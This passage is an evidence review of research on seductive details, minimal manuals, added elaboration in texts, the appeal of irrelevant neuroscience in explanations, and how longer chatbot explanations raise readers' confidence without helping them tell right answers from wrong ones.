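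The dull details therefore did no measurable harm, even though they made the lesson nearly 50% longer. This is good evidence that length alone does not explain the effect, at least when people can take as long as they like. It is hard to write 450 words about plate tectonics that don't help anyone understand it, and Tislar and Steelman suspect that some of the dull sentences accidentally supported the main content.

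The result about learning objectives is puzzling. In the 2020 analysis, a lack of objectives was one of the conditions linked to harm, as its first author explains in The Learning Scientists' *Cut It Out*. But in the 1998 lightning experiments, objectives made no difference to the harm. Tislar and Steelman thought holding the objectives in mind might have overloaded students, but reported mental effort did not differ between the groups.

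Chance may be a better explanation. The groups were small, and most students scored close to full marks on the content test, which left little room to detect differences. Tislar and Steelman say they corrected their follow-up comparisons for multiple testing, but their printed p-values match uncorrected ones. With a correction for three comparisons, the difference between interesting and dull details on the content test would remain significant, but the differences between interesting details and no details would not. It is still unclear whether knowing the goal protects a reader. This matters for chatbots because their users normally have a goal before they start reading.

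### Details in a real genetics course

In *Seductive Details in the Flipped Classroom*, Maloy, Fries and colleagues (2019) tested the effect in two large genetics courses at the University of California, Los Angeles. In a flipped classroom, students watch the lectures at home and use class time for other work. The researchers randomly divided 754 students into two groups. For the first four weeks, they added two clips of about a minute each to one group's lectures for every class. One clip was about how male fruit flies drink more alcohol after potential mates reject them.

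The two groups did equally well on quizzes about the lectures. Most of the questions required students to solve new problems, so the quizzes were close to a test of transfer. Among students who already knew a lot about genetics, those who saw the clips said they had learned more, but their quiz scores were no higher.

This is the strongest single piece of evidence that seductive details can be harmless, because it comes from a large randomised experiment with students who wanted to pass the course. However, the clips were easy to ignore because they had a different presenter, background and title, and students heard in the first lecture that the clips were only for interest and that nobody would have to remember them. A similar notice removed nearly all the harm to recall in the lightning lesson. The clips also added only 17 minutes to 7 hours and 41 minutes of lectures, or less than 4 per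 cent, while many of the text experiments added ten times that proportion.

The quizzes may have missed some harm as well. Students could retake them, and Maloy and colleagues could not tell whether students had shared answers. Their study therefore supports occasional digressions that the teacher clearly labels, but is less informative about asides in the middle of an explanation that look like part of it.

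Pressure to do well might also protect students in real courses. Zambrano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fries and others in which 259 students watched a video about matrices. Seductive details lowered test scores when students were under little pressure, but not when they were under a lot.

### Whether interest pays for itself

People who defend seductive details can reply that most experiments leave out their main benefit, which is to keep people reading. Laboratory participants stay until the end even if they are bored, when elsewhere they would leave. An anecdote that slightly reduces understanding could still be worthwhile if it kept enough people reading.

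This can only work if the details make people more interested or less unhappy, which they sometimes do. *Mitigating the seductive details effect by topic and irrelevance signals* (2025) cites studies in which extra details reduced negative feelings and raised interest and satisfaction, and a few in which these changes improved learning. It concludes that the disadvantages generally seem to outweigh such gains. The clips in the genetics course did not make students more interested, and neither did extra sentences or pictures in an experiment by Turgeon (2019). In that experiment, students took longer to process the text with the extra material but did not learn more.

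Better feelings must then lead people to spend more time on the main material. *The paradox of seduction by irrelevant details* (Sitzmann and Johnson, 2014) tested this in a field study that compared the same trainees in modules with and without such details. The details reduced negative feelings, which indirectly helped learning, but trainees also went through the slides faster and spent less time on the task, which indirectly hurt it. The details also made it harder for trainees who knew little to focus and easier for those who knew a lot.

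Richel (2024) objects in reading-group notes titled *Traci Sitzmann and Stefanie Johnson* that the paper includes 72 correlations with no correction for multiple testing, so about four should look significant by chance. Richel counted 24 that did. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although it could explain individual correlations.

Sitzmann and Johnson also found that dropping out was less closely linked to how well trainees were doing when modules contained seductive details. The jokes and stories may have encouraged struggling trainees to stay, as the defenders would hope, but the link would also weaken if more of the successful trainees left.

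*Seductive Details in MOOCs* (2026) examines 70 massive open online courses to see whether students are more engaged and more successful in courses with seductive details. These courses are a much more realistic setting than a laboratory, and students can easily drop out. But nobody assigned the details at random, and a teacher who takes the trouble to find good stories may also explain things well. A link between stories and success would therefore not show that the stories caused the success.

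A rough calculation shows how many more people would have to finish a lesson for the defenders' argument to hold. Suppose that a lesson raises the scores of people who finish it by one standard deviation, that people who give up learn nothing, and that half of those who start it finish. If seductive details cut the gain by 0.16 standard deviations, the share who finish must rise from 50 to about 60 per cent to make up for the loss. If they cut it by 0.33, the share must rise to about 75 per cent. This could happen in a weeks-long course, but it is less plausible for a four-sentence answer to a question the reader chose to ask, because few people will give up before the end.

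Relevant details can also make an answer interesting. Kripa Sundar, who published the 2020 analysis under the name Sundararajan, told Washington State University that engaging details are still important but should be relevant to the topic. An assistant could liven up its answer about salt and ice by mentioning that sugar melts ice too. Many readers will find this surprising, and it also helps them see that the effect isn't unique to salt.

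## Manuals, textbooks and consumer tables that worked better when cut

An AI assistant that explains why salt melts ice is more likely to add the fact about calcium chloride than the line about salaries. Much of what assistants add is probably relevant but unneeded. Experiments on seductive details are poor evidence about such additions, because they mostly test stories irrelevant to the explanation. Other researchers have tested relevant detail more directly. They took an ordinary textbook, manual or table, cut material its author had thought worth including, and checked whether people did better without it.

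### Textbook chapters and their summaries

Reder and Anderson (1980), in *A comparison of texts and their summaries*, gave students either a college textbook chapter or a summary of its main points, on subjects such as Russian history, African geography and macroeconomics. The chapters had about 5,000 words and the summaries about 1,000, according to a passage from the book *Why We Make Mistakes* on the blog Bakadesuyo (2012). The summaries left out much of what textbook authors write to illustrate and support their points.

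Students who studied the summaries did better on the main points than those who studied the full chapters, whether they were tested after 20 minutes, a week or 6 to 12 months. They were also better at questions that required them to combine facts, and they learned new material on a related subject more easily, even though the full chapters give a student more background to build on.

However, students had the same 20 to 30 minutes with either version. At 250 words a minute, a chapter takes 20 minutes to read and a summary takes four, so students with a summary could read it five times. This helps someone revising for an exam, but not someone who reads a short chatbot answer only once. In a 1982 follow-up, *Effects of spacing and embellishments on memory for the main points of a text*, Reder and Anderson controlled how long people spent on the main points. People still remembered those points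 less well when the text included the details.

Readers of the full chapters might also have done worse because they couldn't identify the main points. Reder and Anderson tested this by underlining those points, but readers of the summaries still did better. Highlighting similarly failed to help readers of the lightning lesson in 1998.

*Effects of Elaborations Included in Textbooks* (Daley and Rawson, 2020) reviews eight earlier studies of whether added detail helps people remember the main ideas of an explanatory text. It helped in five of them, and in the other three it did harm or made no difference. In Daley and Rawson's own two experiments, the added detail took students a lot of extra time, drew their attention away from the main ideas and left them remembering less. By contrast, the dull, irrelevant sentences in Johnston's lightning text did not reduce the time people spent on the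 core sentences. Clearly relevant detail may compete for attention more than clearly irrelevant detail, although the texts and readers were different.

The five favourable studies are hard to dismiss, but they could fit with the others if the quality of the detail matters. Carnegie Mellon University's *Role of Elaboration in Retention of Information*, a summary of Reder's research, takes this view. It says that elaborations learners think up themselves help them remember, while those an author provides get in the way of the main points "unless very well crafted". A student who invents her own example has to understand the point first, and she uses things she already knows, which an author has to guess.

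A newer paper, *Students Learn More with Less Text that Covers the Same Core Topics* (2016), compared a normal lesson with a version that used as little text as possible. Average quiz scores rose from 4.1 to 6.5 with the short lesson, and from 4.0 to 5.1 with the normal one. The paper is on the website of zyBooks, which sells digital textbooks, so a replication by researchers with no commercial interest in the result would be useful.

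### The Minimal Manual

In the 1980s, IBM sold a word processor called the Displaywriter, with a training manual that office workers were supposed to follow step by step. But IBM researchers had found that people using such manuals skipped pages, tried things out and got into trouble. "I want to do something, not learn how to do everything," one user said.

In *The Minimal Manual*, Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues (1987) cut a word-processing manual to 45 pages, less than a quarter of its original length. They removed all repetition, previews, reviews and practice drills, along with the index, the troubleshooting appendix and the welcoming introduction. They also removed or drastically shortened anything unrelated to office work, such as descriptions of the hardware. Learners typed their first document on page 7 instead of page 70.

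In the first experiment, 19 people, most of them professional typists, worked for up to three days in a mock office where the phones rang and memos arrived to be typed. The ten with the Minimal Manual spent about 10 hours learning, 40 per cent less than the nine with the commercial manual. They then completed 2.7 times as many parts of the eight test tasks, partly because people with the commercial manual ran out of time before they reached the harder tasks. On the three basic tasks, the Minimal Manual group completed 50 per cent more.

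A second experiment had 32 participants and lasted a day. Half of them studied the manual for three hours and then had two hours for the tasks. The others got the tasks at the start and had five hours to learn whatever they needed.

| Average score | Minimal Manual | Commercial manual |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of tasks completed, manual first | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Parts of tasks completed, tasks from the start | 13.6 | 11.0 |
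| Test of how the system works, manual first | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Test of how the system works, tasks from the start | 23.8 | 20.4 |

Overall, people with the Minimal Manual completed 58 per cent more than the commercial group. They did more than twice as well if they had studied first, but only 24 per cent better if they had the tasks from the start. With eight people in each group, chance could easily explain why one gap was bigger than the other. We would also expect this difference if people with a job to do skip whatever doesn't help them do it. Chatbot users often have a job to do, so extra detail may harm them less than it harms someone who is studying.

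Scores on the test of how the system works did not differ significantly, so the experiments show that people got more done with the shorter manual, but not that they understood the machine any better.

The Minimal Manual's cuts did not make people spend more time looking things up elsewhere. All 32 people had access to the full set of IBM reference manuals, and 17 used them, but 13 of those 17 had the commercial manual. The commercial group spent more than 20 minutes on average in the reference manuals, compared with two minutes for the Minimal Manual group.

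The main difficulty is that Carroll and colleagues changed much more than the manual's length. They organised the chapters around office tasks, invited learners to explore, and added instructions for recovering from common mistakes. Those instructions could matter a lot, because people in the second experiment spent almost half their time recovering from errors. The new manual targeted three frequent errors, and its users made them about 45 times each, compared with about 73 times for users of the commercial manual. Williams and Farkas, in *Minimalism Reconsidered*, complain that technical writers often take minimalism to mean only brevity.

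Black, Carroll and McGuigan tried to separate some of these changes in *What kind of minimal instruction manual is the most effective* (1987), which compared four manuals for a word processor. One gave only the essential information, another added opportunities to rehearse it, and another added explanations and descriptions that users didn't need. The fourth left users to work out some of the essential information themselves and produced the best learning, especially on realistic tasks. Brevity alone can't explain this result, since the manual with only the essentials was also brief. The effort of working something out seems to have helped people learn it.

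### Choosing a hospital

People also ask chatbots for help choosing between options, and an assistant can easily reply with a table that compares six products on ten features. Research on how to publish hospital ratings is the closest test of whether such a table helps.

*Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments in which people compared hospitals, chose one and answered questions about what they had read. The participants were 303 working-age adults with varied levels of education (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2006, conference presentation). In one experiment, some people saw only the figures that mattered most for the choice, while others also saw less important facts, such as how many beds each hospital had. Those who saw only the most important figures understood more and were more likely to choose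 a good hospital.

The other two experiments changed how the information was presented, for example by rewriting a figure so that a higher number meant better care. Some of the gains therefore came from making the same facts easier to interpret, so "Less is more" describes only part of the evidence. Across the three experiments, the improvements were largest for people who were less comfortable with numbers. A table that one user reads easily may confuse another, and an assistant usually can't tell how comfortable a user is with numbers.

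People's requests for information are not a reliable guide to how much they can use. *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care*, by Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett, notes that consumers often ask for more, although people can take only a few variables into account when they decide. In an experiment it describes, Slovic asked professional horse-race handicappers to predict winners from 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information about the horses. Their predictions were no more accurate with 40 than with 5, but they became more confident. More detail can therefore fail to improve a decision even when experts are using facts they consider relevant.

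### When added text helps

Carroll and colleagues also found places where their manual was too short. Early testers could not understand why a document needed a name before they had written it. The researchers added almost half a page that compared this to naming a baby before it is born and explained that the name would help people find their letter later. None of this had been in the commercial manual.

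In *The role of elaborations in learning a skill from an instructional text* (1986), Reder, Charney and Morgan taught people to use a personal computer from manuals with different kinds of added detail. Examples of correctly typed commands helped people finish their tasks faster, but extra explanation of the underlying concepts did not. A rule such as "type the command, then the name of the file" leaves a beginner unsure about spaces and punctuation, and an example shows where they go. The concepts might have been more helpful to someone who wanted to know why the computer works as it does, but the tasks didn't require that knowledge.

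In an explanation of how something works, the most useful addition is often a connection between two facts. The answer "Salt dissolves in the film of water. The ice melts" leaves out the connection, which is that the salt takes the place of some water molecules, so fewer freeze back on. A chemist can fill that gap without noticing it, but a child can't.

In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), McNamara, Kintsch, Songer and Kintsch gave junior high school students one of three versions of a biology text. The students did better with clearer organisation and more explanation. In another experiment, students read one of four versions of a science text, which differed in whether each sentence connected explicitly to the next and whether the overall structure was clear. Students who knew little about the subject did best when the text made both explicit. Those who knew more did better when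 the text left gaps, though only on questions that required inference or problem solving, not on simple recall.

Voss and Silfies (1996), in *Learning from History Text*, found that how much people learned from a history text depended on their reading ability when the text spelled out the causes of events, and on their prior knowledge when it didn't. The added causes seem to have made up for knowledge that readers otherwise needed.

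After a later study of fourth graders, McNamara concluded that adding words like "therefore" was unlikely to help young readers with a difficult text unless it also included more explanation. A child who doesn't know that molecules are always leaving the ice, for example, would still need that fact explained.

### The expertise reversal effect

The results for knowledgeable students are an example of the *expertise reversal effect*, in which help for beginners can hinder people who know more. It can happen to the same person over time. In 1998, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller followed trainees who were learning to read electrical wiring diagrams. At first they learned more from diagrams with explanatory text. After more training, they did better with the diagrams alone.

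One of the two main explanations, from cognitive load theory, is that experts waste effort reading what they already know. The other, from McNamara and her co-authors, is that knowledgeable readers make too little effort when a text has no gaps to make them think. They argue that very explicit writing is "not only annoying, but also prevents the audience from actively processing" it (quoted in Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing*, 2022).

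The explanations lead to different advice. If the problem is wasted effort, an assistant should give an expert a shorter answer that is still complete. If the problem is too little effort, it should leave something for her to work out, as the most successful of the four word-processor manuals did. That may suit a student, but it would irritate an engineer who has to decide tonight what to put on a bridge and wants the right answer more than to remember the reasoning next month. Leaving gaps is also risky when the assistant is unsure how much the user knows, because a gap that makes one reader think will leave another stuck.

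### Missing links and details to sort through

These experiments suggest judging an added sentence by whether this particular reader needs it to get from one step of the answer to the next, or from the answer to what she wants to do. If she doesn't need it, it only gives her more to read, compare with her question and set aside.

How technical or basic a sentence sounds is a poor guide to whether it should be cut. Carroll and colleagues kept the explanation that the Displaywriter stored each blank line as a special "carrier return" character, even though it sounds like background. New users often added blank lines by accident and wanted to remove them, but it would not have occurred to them that an empty line contained a character they could delete. The description of the status line was no more technical, but people could type and print a letter without it.

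A writer can apply the test by deleting a sentence and asking what the reader can no longer work out or do. If the answer about salt leaves out the film of water on the ice, a child may wonder how salt can dissolve in something solid, but she doesn't need to read about calcium chloride. A chemist may not need to be told about the film either, because she can supply that step herself.

Many of an assistant's caveats are essential to a few readers and useless to the rest. The Minimal Manual put a small triangle next to its advice on mistakes and began each piece with the situation it was for, such as "If you typed the wrong ID letter". Someone who had typed the right letter could stop reading after a few words. An assistant can do the same by writing "If the ice is on a new concrete drive" before its warning about damage, so that people without one can skip the rest. Carroll and colleagues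 didn't test this device separately from their other changes, but it should help readers tell much faster whether a caveat applies to them.

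## Explanations that readers rate higher although they are no better

Developers could detect harmful extra detail from users' ratings if it made answers less satisfying as well as harder to understand. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea separately, and evidence on one part doesn't settle the others. Some asked whether people like explanations with extra detail, others whether people notice when the detail harms their understanding, and a few whether people learn less from explanations they like.

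### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008 Deena Skolnick Weisberg and four colleagues asked people how satisfying they found explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble seeing someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves, which only restates the finding.

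Some participants read versions that also attributed the curse to frontal lobe circuits "known to be involved in self-knowledge". This detail only locates the mistake in the brain without explaining why people make it, although it sounds like a cause.

The researchers tested 81 novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. But adding irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, and the students were even more attracted to it than the novices. The experts did not find the bad explanations more satisfying with it, and they found the good ones less satisfying. A writer who went by the experts' ratings would have removed the neuroscience, but people who ask an assistant to explain something are usually more like the novices, whose ratings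 would have led the writer to keep it.

### Length, jargon and smaller parts

The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, so readers might have preferred them for their length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effects of length and neuroscience by writing a long and a short version of each explanation, with and without neuroscience. To lengthen the explanations without neuroscience, they added psychological wording of no value. The raters, 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers, used a scale from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying).

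| Difference between the explanations | Lower average rating | Higher average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Circular or good | −0.13 (circular) | 0.58 (good) |
| Without or with irrelevant neuroscience | 0.11 (without) | 0.34 (with) |
| Short or long | 0.12 (short) | 0.34 (long) |

Extra length raised ratings by 0.22 points, and adding neuroscience raised them by about the same amount. Each gain is about a third of the 0.71-point gap between good and circular explanations. The two effects were independent, so a long, circular explanation that mentions the brain should close nearly two thirds of that gap. The preference for longer explanations is an example of *length bias*, a tendency to favour longer answers more than their quality warrants. The effect is small compared with how much individual ratings vary (a d of roughly 0.13), but a developer who averages thousands of ratings could easily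 detect it.

Padding an explanation does not always raise its ratings. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students and found that superfluous neuroscience raised ratings of both good and circular explanations. Superfluous social psychology also made the explanations longer but did not raise their ratings, as Weisberg and colleagues report.

In a second experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, 260 people saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or said that they were equal. They chose the good one in 63.5 per cent of cases when neither mentioned the brain, and in 72 per cent when both did. When only the bad one mentioned it, the figure fell to 51.7 per cent, mainly because of the undergraduates. The neuroscience seems to have counted in favour of whichever explanation contained it, since people could still tell good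 explanations from bad ones when both did.

In a third experiment, people rated explanations that mentioned "brain scans" as highly as ones that mentioned "fMRI scans" and named parts of the brain, so the higher ratings did not come from technical vocabulary. An assistant that avoids jargon can therefore still make a weak explanation look better than it is.

In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested whether people like any explanation that refers to smaller parts or more basic processes. They used findings from six sciences. One was that male anole lizards bob their heads more when another male is nearby. The explanation was that the lizards are defending their territory, and half of the participants also read that aggression is associated with testosterone. Experts had confirmed that such additions explained nothing further, and the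 two versions of each explanation differed in length by at most four words.

Across all six sciences, the additions raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26. Taken individually, the effect was statistically significant only in psychology and borderline in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. In social science, added psychology lowered ratings from 1.13 to 0.90. People generally seem to mildly prefer this kind of detail, but the preference depends on what the detail is.

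*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites experiments in which people also preferred explanations that listed more causes, or that named the phenomenon without explaining it further. An assistant could probably make its answer about salt and ice more satisfying by adding "This is called freezing-point depression", although the name wouldn't help a child understand why the ice melts.

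### Replications that failed or went the other way

Later studies have not supported a related claim, that pictures of the brain make an article more convincing. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, which did not reproduce the original effect. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (Farah and Hook, 2013) reviews the research and finds "little empirical support" for the idea that such pictures are unusually influential. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also found that pictures added nothing to the effect of the text.

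The effect of neuroscience text has held up better. *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) summarises a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a small to moderate effect that varied a lot between experiments. Irrelevant neuroscience increased people's satisfaction and sense of understanding more than it changed how convincing they found an argument or their verdicts as mock jurors.

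The clearest contrary result is in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), which reports ratings by 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen from 2008 to 2022. Each student rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, so students rated the shorter version higher. The bad explanation got about the same rating without neuroscience (−0.04) as with it (0.07).

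The setting may have contributed, because the session was about science communication and included a discussion of why clarity matters. But in an online experiment by Väth and colleagues with 430 participants, people with university degrees also liked the good explanation of the curse of knowledge best when it left out neuroscience. Perhaps the frontal lobe is an unconvincing addition to that explanation. Across all 18 findings in the experiment, however, neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise grew.

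Ratings also depend on whether readers already agree with the conclusion. In Scurich and Shniderman (2014), *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, people found the neuroscience in a newspaper article persuasive when the result matched their beliefs, and criticised the same study when it didn't. Every version of the article included neuroscience, so the experiments don't show how much the neuroscience contributed.

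### Precise details and irrelevant ones

Experiments on everyday events show that people's liking for precise detail is different from their attitude to irrelevant detail. In one, 61 people read a newspaper report about a landslide and rated three explanations of it:

- The *abstract* explanation blamed a steep slope, fine soil particles and sparse vegetation.
- The *concrete* explanation gave figures instead, such as a slope of 37 degrees and vegetation covering 13 per cent of the hill.
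- The *irrelevant* explanation added to the concrete one the colour of the soil, whether the plants were edible and where the hill was in relation to a local festival.

The abstract explanation got the lowest ratings, and the other two did about equally well. When the researchers asked what had caused the landslide, the same people said that the irrelevant facts had little to do with it. They could tell that the facts were irrelevant, but they did not rate the explanation lower for including them. Another 61 people responded in much the same way to explanations of a poor strawberry harvest.

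In a simpler test, people rated pairs of explanations for 12 events on a slider from "poor" to "excellent". In one pair, both explanations attributed Michael's car accident to eight vodka shots and three glasses of gin and tonic, which had slowed his reactions. One of them also included the irrelevant detail that he drank them at Joe's bar. Across the 12 events, a detail of this kind lowered the average rating from 76 to 70. With 12 other events, it made almost no difference (75 and 74).

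None of these experiments found that adding irrelevant facts made an explanation more appealing. People preferred explanations that were precise about the cause. Explanations that listed Michael's drinks, or gave similar specifics, scored 77, and ones that used phrases like "an excessive amount of alcohol" scored 67. This preference reversed when the precise term didn't make the cause clear. For example, one explanation of a warehouse fire blamed ethyl chloride, and another blamed a highly flammable material. Explanations like the first averaged 68, and ones like the second about 82.

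The results therefore support the claim that people often tolerate irrelevant detail, but not the claim that they like it. The experiments concerned single events, and someone reading about a particular landslide may want to picture the hill. People who ask why landslides happen in general might be less tolerant of details such as the colour of the soil, but the experiments did not test that.

### An apple on a towel

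People may tolerate extra detail because they don't notice that it slows them down. To test this, researchers have to measure both how people judge the detail and how it affects them. *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* (Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira, 2006) measured both, using instructions for moving objects.

The philosopher Paul Grice thought people follow certain principles in conversation. One is the *maxim of quantity*, which is to say as much as the listener needs and no more. Saying too much can mislead a listener who expects the speaker to follow it. If there is only one apple and someone asks you to pass "the large apple", you may look around for a small one.

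People regularly say more than they need to, even though every extra word takes effort. In the first experiment, ten students told another person how to move objects on a table, such as an apple on a towel. When there were two apples, the students specified which one they meant 98 per cent of the time. When there was only one, "the apple" would have been enough, but they added a description such as "on the towel" 30 per cent of the time.

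In the second experiment, 22 listeners saw photographs from before and after a move, and rated recorded instructions for it from 1 (incorrect) to 5 (perfect). One of the short instructions turned out to be a poor test. "Put the apple on the towel" sounds odd when the apple is already on a towel, so Engelhardt and colleagues changed it to "the other towel" and repeated the experiment. The fair comparisons, all with a single apple, came out like this:

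| Comparison | Short instruction | With the unneeded "on the towel" |
|---|---|---|
| Apple to box, first run | 4.91 | 4.30 |
| Apple to box, second run | 4.64 | 4.21 |
| Apple to other towel, second run | 4.69 | 4.41 |

The difference in the first run was statistically significant, but those in the second were not. Engelhardt and colleagues concluded that listeners do not judge the longer instructions any worse. This seems too strong, since the short instruction scored higher each time and a small experiment can easily miss a modest preference. It is safer to conclude that listeners minded the extra words only a little, and still rated the longer instructions well above "adequate" (3 on the scale).

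In the third experiment, 21 other students moved real objects while a head-mounted camera tracked their eyes. Those who heard "Put the apple in the box" almost never looked at the empty towel on the table. Those who heard "Put the apple on the towel in the box" often looked at it as soon as they heard "towel", as if the apple had to go there. They were then about 300 milliseconds slower to look at the box. They still almost always moved the apple to the right place, so the harm would not have shown up in a test that recorded only whether they followed the instruction.

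Engelhardt and colleagues think listeners are unaware of this confusion, because it passes quickly and people make most eye movements unconsciously. That is plausible, but it is an inference. One group rated the instructions and a different group had their eyes tracked, and the researchers did not ask the second group whether anything had confused them.

The wording may also matter more than the unneeded information. In a 1995 experiment that Engelhardt and colleagues describe, listeners looked at the wrong towel 55 per cent of the time when they heard "the apple on the towel", but almost never when they heard "the apple that's on the towel". The second phrase is just as unnecessary, but it can't be misread as saying where to put the apple. In a 1982 study, unneeded descriptions such as "the red apple" helped people find things more efficiently, perhaps because a colour is easy to search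 for.

Davies and Katsos (2013) dispute that listeners are so tolerant. In *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?*, they found that both speakers and listeners are sensitive to too much information as well as too little, and they attributed the earlier result to features of the situation Engelhardt's listeners were in. Engelhardt's team replied in *Are listeners 'fully' Gricean?* that they had never said people were completely insensitive to the maxim. The disagreement is partly about degree, and the ratings in the table fit a mild dislike of extra words better than complete indifference.

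### Liking an explanation without learning more from it

The worst case for a developer would be that people give higher ratings to additions that make them understand less. There is little direct evidence of this, because few researchers have measured both ratings and understanding in the same people. The experiments on irrelevant neuroscience mostly collected ratings, and Bennett and McLaughlin say that the neuroscience does not objectively change understanding. Readers who feel they have understood more are therefore mistaken, but they have not necessarily understood less.

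The genetics course supports the same conclusion, since the clips left knowledgeable students feeling they had learned more but did not change their quiz scores. The closest evidence of a real conflict between readers' ratings and their learning is Johnston's finding that interesting details harmed memory more than boring ones. But one group of students rated the sentences for interest and another took the memory test, and finding a sentence interesting is not the same as thinking it improves the explanation.

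Ratings can fail to show that a detail harms understanding even when the detail doesn't raise them. If an aside lowers understanding but leaves the rating unchanged, a developer who looks only at ratings has no reason to remove it.

Asking people to compare two answers, as developers often do to collect training data, may not solve this. In the meta-analysis, irrelevant neuroscience had a stronger effect when people could compare the same material with and without it. But when people compared two explanations of Michael's accident, irrelevant details such as the name of the bar lowered their ratings. The results may differ because anyone can see that a bar's name is irrelevant, but it takes some knowledge to see that a reference to the frontal lobe explains nothing.

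If so, readers should be more likely to mark an answer down for the line about salaries than for the fact about calcium chloride. A child can tell that the history of a word doesn't explain why ice melts, but she may well rate the answer higher for mentioning heat, even if that detail misleads her.

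## Longer chatbot explanations and misplaced confidence

Extra detail can affect whether people believe a chatbot's answer, even if the detail is all true, because a long explanation may make a wrong answer look well supported. Several teams have tested this by showing people right and wrong chatbot answers, with more or less explanation, and asking how confident they were in each one.

### Calibration and discrimination

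*Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often the answers are right. *Discrimination* is how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A person can be good at one and bad at the other.

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets six right. Anna gives every answer a 60 per cent chance of being right. Her calibration is perfect, but she can't tell which answers to trust. Ben gives the six right answers 90 per cent and the four wrong ones 80 per cent. His discrimination is perfect, since he is always more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, but 80 per cent is far too high for the wrong answers.

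To measure calibration error, researchers group the answers by how confident the person was, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Anna's error is zero. Ben's confidence is 10 points too low for six answers and 80 points too high for four:

calibration error = (6 × 10 + 4 × 80) / 10 = 38 percentage points

The discrimination score compares each of a person's right answers with each of their wrong ones. It is the share of these pairs in which the person was more confident in the right answer, with ties counting as half. Ben scores 1, while Anna scores 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

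If longer explanations led Anna to say she was 80 per cent confident in every answer, she would trust the chatbot more but be no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Her calibration error would rise to 20 points, and her discrimination would stay at 0.5.

### Nine kinds of explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found something similar in experiments with 301 people, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their university announced the paper's publication in Nature Machine Intelligence (UC Irvine, 2025). Each participant saw 40 questions with a chatbot's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and from a small version of GPT-4o for trivia questions.

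In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues compared these people's confidence with the models' confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. The last row for each measure comes from a second experiment.

| Measure | Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (points) | The model's | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
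| | Readers', default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| | Readers', wording matched to the model's confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing) | The model's | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| | Readers', default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| | Readers', wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Readers given the default explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were right. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

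In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers that varied in length and expressed certainty. The models wrote that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer, then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length of the long explanations was 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and that of the short ones was 24 to 34. Answers with no explanation, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", had about nine words.

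People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

Steyvers and colleagues show the average confidence for each explanation length only in a chart, and report the evidence as Bayes factors. The Bayes factor for long versus short explanations is 25, which means the results are 25 times more likely if length affects confidence than if it doesn't. For short explanations versus none, it is over 100. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect, so a small effect can have a large Bayes factor if there is enough data. For discrimination, the evidence favours no difference between long explanations and none by about four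 to one.

The extra words were sometimes informative. In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the reader has to say what the two carts then have in common. The long explanations mention conservation of momentum, which might help someone who wants to understand collisions but was extraneous to the reader's task of judging whether the chatbot had picked the right option.

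Some of the explanations also differed in more than length. When GPT-3.5 had to express uncertainty about the carts, its short explanation ended by naming a different option as correct. Its long explanation began with doubts but then gave reasons why the original answer was probably right. Readers therefore had good reason, apart from length, to be more confident after the long version. This problem should matter less for explanations that expressed certainty, since both versions then supported the same answer.

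Brief statements of certainty were much more useful to readers than long explanations, provided the statements were accurate. To estimate how useful, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the model gave its answer a low probability. Readers' discrimination was then between 0.65 and 0.69. The team chose the cut-offs for "low" and "high" that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result, but the average over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5 was still 0.65.

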